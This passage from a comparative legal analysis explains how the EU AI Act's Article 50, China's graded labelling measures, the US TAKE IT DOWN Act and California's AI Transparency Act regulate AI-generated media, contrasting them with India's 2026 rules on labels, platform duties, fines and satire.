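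Article 50 poses less risk to a European satirist than the 2026 rules pose to an Indian one. It does not require anyone to block or remove a deceptive video, so a satirist whose work is misjudged normally faces only an unwanted notice. National laws on defamation, data protection and personal images still apply.

### Private users and platforms

Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't bind people who use AI in a purely personal capacity. The Commission's examples of excluded uses include individuals who make deepfakes and spread them on social media. A man who generates a picture of his neighbour taking a bribe and posts it out of spite therefore has no duty under the Act to label it. If he regularly made money this way, he would become a deployer and have to label the pictures. A fraudster is also legally a deployer, but is unlikely to add a label.

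A platform that only hosts a synthetic picture has no labelling duty under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission "strongly encouraged" such services to preserve marks and help people detect synthetic content. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks. It lists prominent markings on deceptive media as one way to do so, whatever software made the media. Platforms can choose other measures, so this is weaker than India's requirement to ask every uploader whether their content is synthetic and check the answer. The DSA also keeps immunity for hosts that don't know about illegal material, and bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users' posts.

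EU law requires providers of generative AI to mark their output but does not require most platforms to check for the marker, although labelling depends on both steps.

### Deadlines, the code of practice and fines

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not change Article 50's starting date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Deployers and providers of newer systems got no extra time. Deepfakes generated before 2 August do not have to be labelled retroactively.

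The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June to help companies comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the code generally requires providers to use several layers of marking. Using several layers makes sense because metadata and watermarks fail in different ways.

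The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have judged the code adequate. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information. The code gives signatories specific measures to implement, although Orrick points out that signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. India has no official standard of this kind for what counts as an "easily noticeable" label or a "reasonable" technical measure.

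National market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products, enforce most of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The Commission's AI Office enforces the article instead when one corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large platform. Grok, which xAI built and people use within X, seems to meet both conditions.

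The Omnibus gave the AI Office detailed powers over those systems. It can order access to a system, inspect offices, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. The AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company broke the law, and must publish its decision. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. MeitY can threaten a platform's safe harbour without following any such procedure.

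By early December 2026, Article 50 had applied for four months and the marking duty for older systems for a few days, which is too short a time to tell whether the fines work. Product regulators tend to start with requests for information, and an investigation of a large AI company would probably take a year or more.

### The EU's ban on "nudification" tools

Labels don't help people depicted in fake nudes, so the Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and breaches carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of turnover.

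The ban covers apps made for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters and refusal training. A provider with reasonable safeguards doesn't break the law just because a user gets past them. After the Grok scandal, the Internet Freedom Foundation proposed something similar for India, with compulsory testing before release.

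The ban covers realistic pictures that expose intimate parts or show explicit sexual activity, but not partial nudity that does neither. Many Grok users asked the chatbot to put women in bikinis, and the ban might not cover those pictures.

### China's graded notices

China began with rules on "deep synthesis", its term for synthetic media, which took effect in January 2023. According to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, these introduced visible labels for material likely to confuse the public, as well as embedded labels. Detailed measures followed in March 2025 and have applied since 1 September 2025. *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Mok, 2025) lists four issuing agencies: the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator.

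In China, the company behind a generator must embed metadata that identifies the content as synthetic, names the provider and gives the file a code, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. It must also add a visible label if the output could mislead people. China's rules cover text, unlike India's. A chatbot must place a notice in or around its answer, and a file that the user downloads must carry the label too, according to the law firm Covington's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). A compulsory national standard requires the lettering on a picture to be at least 5 per cent of the height or width of the picture, whichever is shorter, and a video to show its label for at least two seconds. India considered a fixed label size but dropped the idea.

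China's labelling measures have no special rule for satire. A user, such as an artist, can ask the company for a copy without the visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The company must keep a record of the request for at least six months, so the user loses some anonymity.

Under Article 6, the label a platform must put on a post depends on the evidence that the post is synthetic. If the metadata shows that it is, the platform must label it as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares the post synthetic, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it must label the post as suspected to be AI-generated. The platform then adds its own metadata so that the next service can recognise the file.

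These grades are more honest than India's single label, which states as fact what may be a detector's guess. They don't make the detector any better. Take the earlier example of 10 million uploads, 200,000 of them synthetic, and a detector that catches 90 per cent of synthetic files and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine ones. If 60,000 of the synthetic files arrive with readable metadata and uploaders declare half of the rest, the notices look like this:

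| Notice | Files | Actually synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Possibly AI-generated | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Suspected to be AI-generated | 553,000 | 63,000 |

Only about 11 per cent of the "suspected" files are synthetic. As with India's declarations, the detector's flags become less reliable as the earlier steps catch more files. A platform would have to reserve the "suspected" notice for strong evidence, or viewers would learn to ignore it. The "possibly" notice may instead understate the likelihood that a file is synthetic, because few people would call their own genuine video fake. An exception might be someone who posts real footage of an official's misconduct and declares it synthetic in the hope of avoiding punishment.

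China also requires people who post synthetic content to declare it, and nobody there may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label or supply tools for doing so. India's ban on removing markers applies only to services. China's measures contain no fines of their own, so each of the four agencies punishes breaches under existing laws.

Companies complied quickly, at least in public. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported that DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, SenseTime, Douyin and Xiaohongshu had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools when the measures took effect. Zhipu's chatbot added a disclaimer to text that users copied. The rules followed a three-month national campaign against AI misuse, so the companies had good reason to expect enforcement. The report does not measure how many synthetic posts the tools miss or how many genuine ones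 they mislabel.

### Section 230 in the United States

The United States has no federal law that requires labels on synthetic media in general, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 would make India's method hard to copy. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This immunity has exceptions, including federal criminal law, intellectual property and some sex trafficking claims, but it does not require due diligence or lapse when the service learns that a post is unlawful. A platform that ignores a complaint about a defamatory deepfake generally keeps its immunity. Section 230 separately protects platforms that remove, in good faith, material they consider objectionable, whereas Indian platforms must rely on a ministry rule for similar protection.

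In the United States, section 230 protects a service only against claims over information provided by others, and a company that helps to develop content counts as a provider of that content. The makers of an image generator may therefore have no immunity for its pictures. It is similarly unclear whether section 79 protects AI companies in India.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress made a narrow exception to this hands-off approach in May 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. The test for a deepfake is whether a "reasonable person" would find it indistinguishable from an authentic image, a standard that India's definition leaves out.

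Since 19 May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images, and identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. India gives platforms two hours, but a victim's complaint there does not require them to search for copies. US law requires platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to find copies, but Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that it is unclear what this involves.

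The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. It can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The FTC (2026) also opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore them. Orrick reports that the agency wrote to at least 15 leading companies before the deadline and sent warning letters to a dozen unnamed companies the day after, without formally finding that any had broken the law. Federal prosecutors in New York also announced the arrest of two people under the Act. These early steps show that a regulator can press a dozen companies at once, which no individual victim could do, but they do not show how many images were removed faster as a result.

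### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act is the American law closest to Article 50. The legislature passed it in 2024 and later delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026. The Act applies to companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than one million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. These companies must embed a hidden disclosure in each file, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free public detection tool, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

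The visible label is therefore the user's choice. The houseboat owner could decline it, and viewers would learn that the woman is artificial only if they ran the file through a detection tool or the platform displayed its hidden data. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, an amending bill, requires platforms to display this data from 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the duty covers social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must check for provenance data that follows recognised standards, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove it. They don't have to run classifiers on unmarked files, so they avoid most false labels but miss most deliberate fakes.

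Sites that offer AI models for download come under the Act at the same time, and makers of cameras and phones follow in 2028 (Harry Chambers, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2026). Device makers will have to let people embed proof that a picture came from a camera. Such proof could help owners of genuine footage, who have few ways to contest a false AI label in India.

A company that breaks the Act owes $5,000 per violation, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*, and each day counts as a new violation. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue for the money. A year of continuous breach would cost about $1.8 million, a serious sum for a start-up but negligible for a company like Google.

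### The rulings on election deepfakes

California also passed two laws in 2024 that restricted election deepfakes directly, but a federal judge blocked them. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing deceptive AI material about elections in the 120 days before a vote. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged both laws. X Corp and the satirical site The Babylon Bee also brought challenges.

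In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked most of AB 2839 because it was not the least restrictive way to protect elections. The law allowed labelled parody, but required lettering so large that it would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. The judge thought this would obscure the joke. India's abandoned 10 per cent label was much smaller, but critics could have made a similar complaint about it.

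In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge Mendez (2025) permanently blocked California's AB 2839 in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes pose risks to elections but wrote that "the government may not dictate the canon of comedy", as quoted in The Washington Times (2025). Earlier that month he had also struck down AB 2655, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). That law failed on a different ground, its conflict with Section 230, which overrides state laws that would hold platforms responsible for users' posts.

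California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. The institute, which represents Kohls, also argues that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, so the law could fail even if the appeals court reads Section 230 more narrowly.

The two rulings show how much of India's system depends on Indian law. MeitY can make removal of deceptive videos a condition of immunity because Parliament let it set conditions. An American state cannot add conditions to the immunity in Section 230, and a law aimed at deceptive political speech must also survive the strictest constitutional test. The Indian Constitution permits restrictions on speech on more grounds than the American one does.

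### Fines compared with loss of safe harbour

A regulator can measure how reliably a video generator's marks survive, which a court can't do in a lawsuit over one post. An official can make a hundred clips, compress them as a messaging app would, and count how many keep their marks. A poor result could justify an order to fix the system even if none of the clips had harmed anyone. An Indian court would usually have no occasion to act on such a result.

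The design of a labelling duty probably affects accuracy more than the fine does. Article 50 and California's Act put the main burden on companies that already know their output is synthetic and so don't have to guess. India and China also expect platforms to identify files of unknown origin, and a large fine for missing a synthetic file would push a platform to lower its detector's threshold and label more genuine footage as synthetic. None of these laws appears to set a specific penalty for wrongly labelling a real video. If India moved to fines without changing Rule 4(1A), its labels could become less reliable.

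A fine for omitting a label suppresses little lawful speech, because the cheapest way to comply is to add the label. A fine for failing to remove a post gives platforms a reason to delete lawful posts too. Suppose a post earns a platform 5 cents and the FTC penalises every valid request that the platform ignores. Removal is then cheaper whenever the chance that the request is valid exceeds about one in a million. The TAKE IT DOWN Act strengthens this incentive by protecting platforms from liability for good-faith removals, even if the image turns out to be lawful. In practice the FTC will penalise few failures, and the Act covers only intimate images, where a mistaken removal rarely harms the public. A similar fine for "deceptive" political videos would do far more harm.

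It also matters who imposes the fine. A company can contest an EU fine before an independent court, and the DSA requires platforms to give users reasons and a way to appeal when they remove users' posts. In China, the agency that leads on labelling also runs online censorship, so a record of who asked for an unlabelled picture could be used for both. Fines imposed by MeitY in India would raise a similar worry.

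For companies that build or deploy models, the main gain would be certainty about whether the law applies to them. Under EU law, a company that sells an image generator under its own name is a provider, whether or not the generator counts as an intermediary. A greeting-card firm in Jaipur that licenses a foreign model and offers it to European customers under its own brand would probably be a provider too. If the firm used the model only to design its own cards, it would be a deployer. Under California law, the developer's contract must require the card firm to keep the hidden disclosure working, and the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the firm has disabled it. India's rules don't specify whether the developer or the card firm is responsible for stripped metadata.

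Small companies also fare better under graded penalties. The four-person dubbing start-up in Pune would fall below California's threshold. Article 50 can apply to companies outside the EU, so the start-up could be fined if customers used its videos there, but it would face the lower of the EU's two maximum fines. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires labels on generative AI output, with a lighter rule for artistic works. The South Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, whereas India gave everyone ten days to comply.

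Open-weight models remain hard to regulate everywhere. Article 50 covers open-source systems but not a model published on its own, though the Commission encourages developers to build marking into such models. From 2027, California will bar sites that distribute models from knowingly offering a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. That might keep the best-known unmarked generators off the largest sites, but it won't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

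The table compares the four jurisdictions as of early December 2026.

| | India | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 February 2026 | 2 August 2026; marks on older systems' output by 2 December | 1 September 2025 | TAKE IT DOWN removals: 19 May 2026. California: 2 August 2026 |
| Who bears the duty | Intermediaries, including toolmakers and large platforms | Providers and professional deployers | Generators, platforms and users | Federal: platforms for user posts. California: large generators, then large platforms from 2027 |
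| What needs a mark | Realistic audio and visual depictions of people or events, both visibly and in the file | AI output, including text, in the file; deepfakes and some text visibly | AI output, including text, in the file; potentially misleading output visibly | Federal: nothing. California: images, audio and video in the file; visible label optional |
| Main exceptions | Routine editing, good-faith documents, accessibility | Standard editing, personal use; lighter disclosure for evident art and satire | Copy without visible label on request, with a record kept | California: text, and generators with a million users or fewer |
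| Platform's check | User declaration and technical verification | None under the AI Act; risk measures for very large platforms | Metadata, declaration, other traces; three grades of notice | California: provenance data, from 2027 |
| Enforcer | Courts, usually in a case about another wrong | National authorities and the AI Office | Four government agencies | FTC; California's attorney general and local government lawyers |
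| Penalty | Loss of safe harbour | Up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover | Set by other laws | Federal: $53,088 per violation. California: $5,000 per violation per day |
| Record so far | Notices and threats; no known ruling that a platform lost protection over synthetic media | Too recent to judge | Large companies added labels and detection tools | FTC warning letters; a judge struck down two California election laws |
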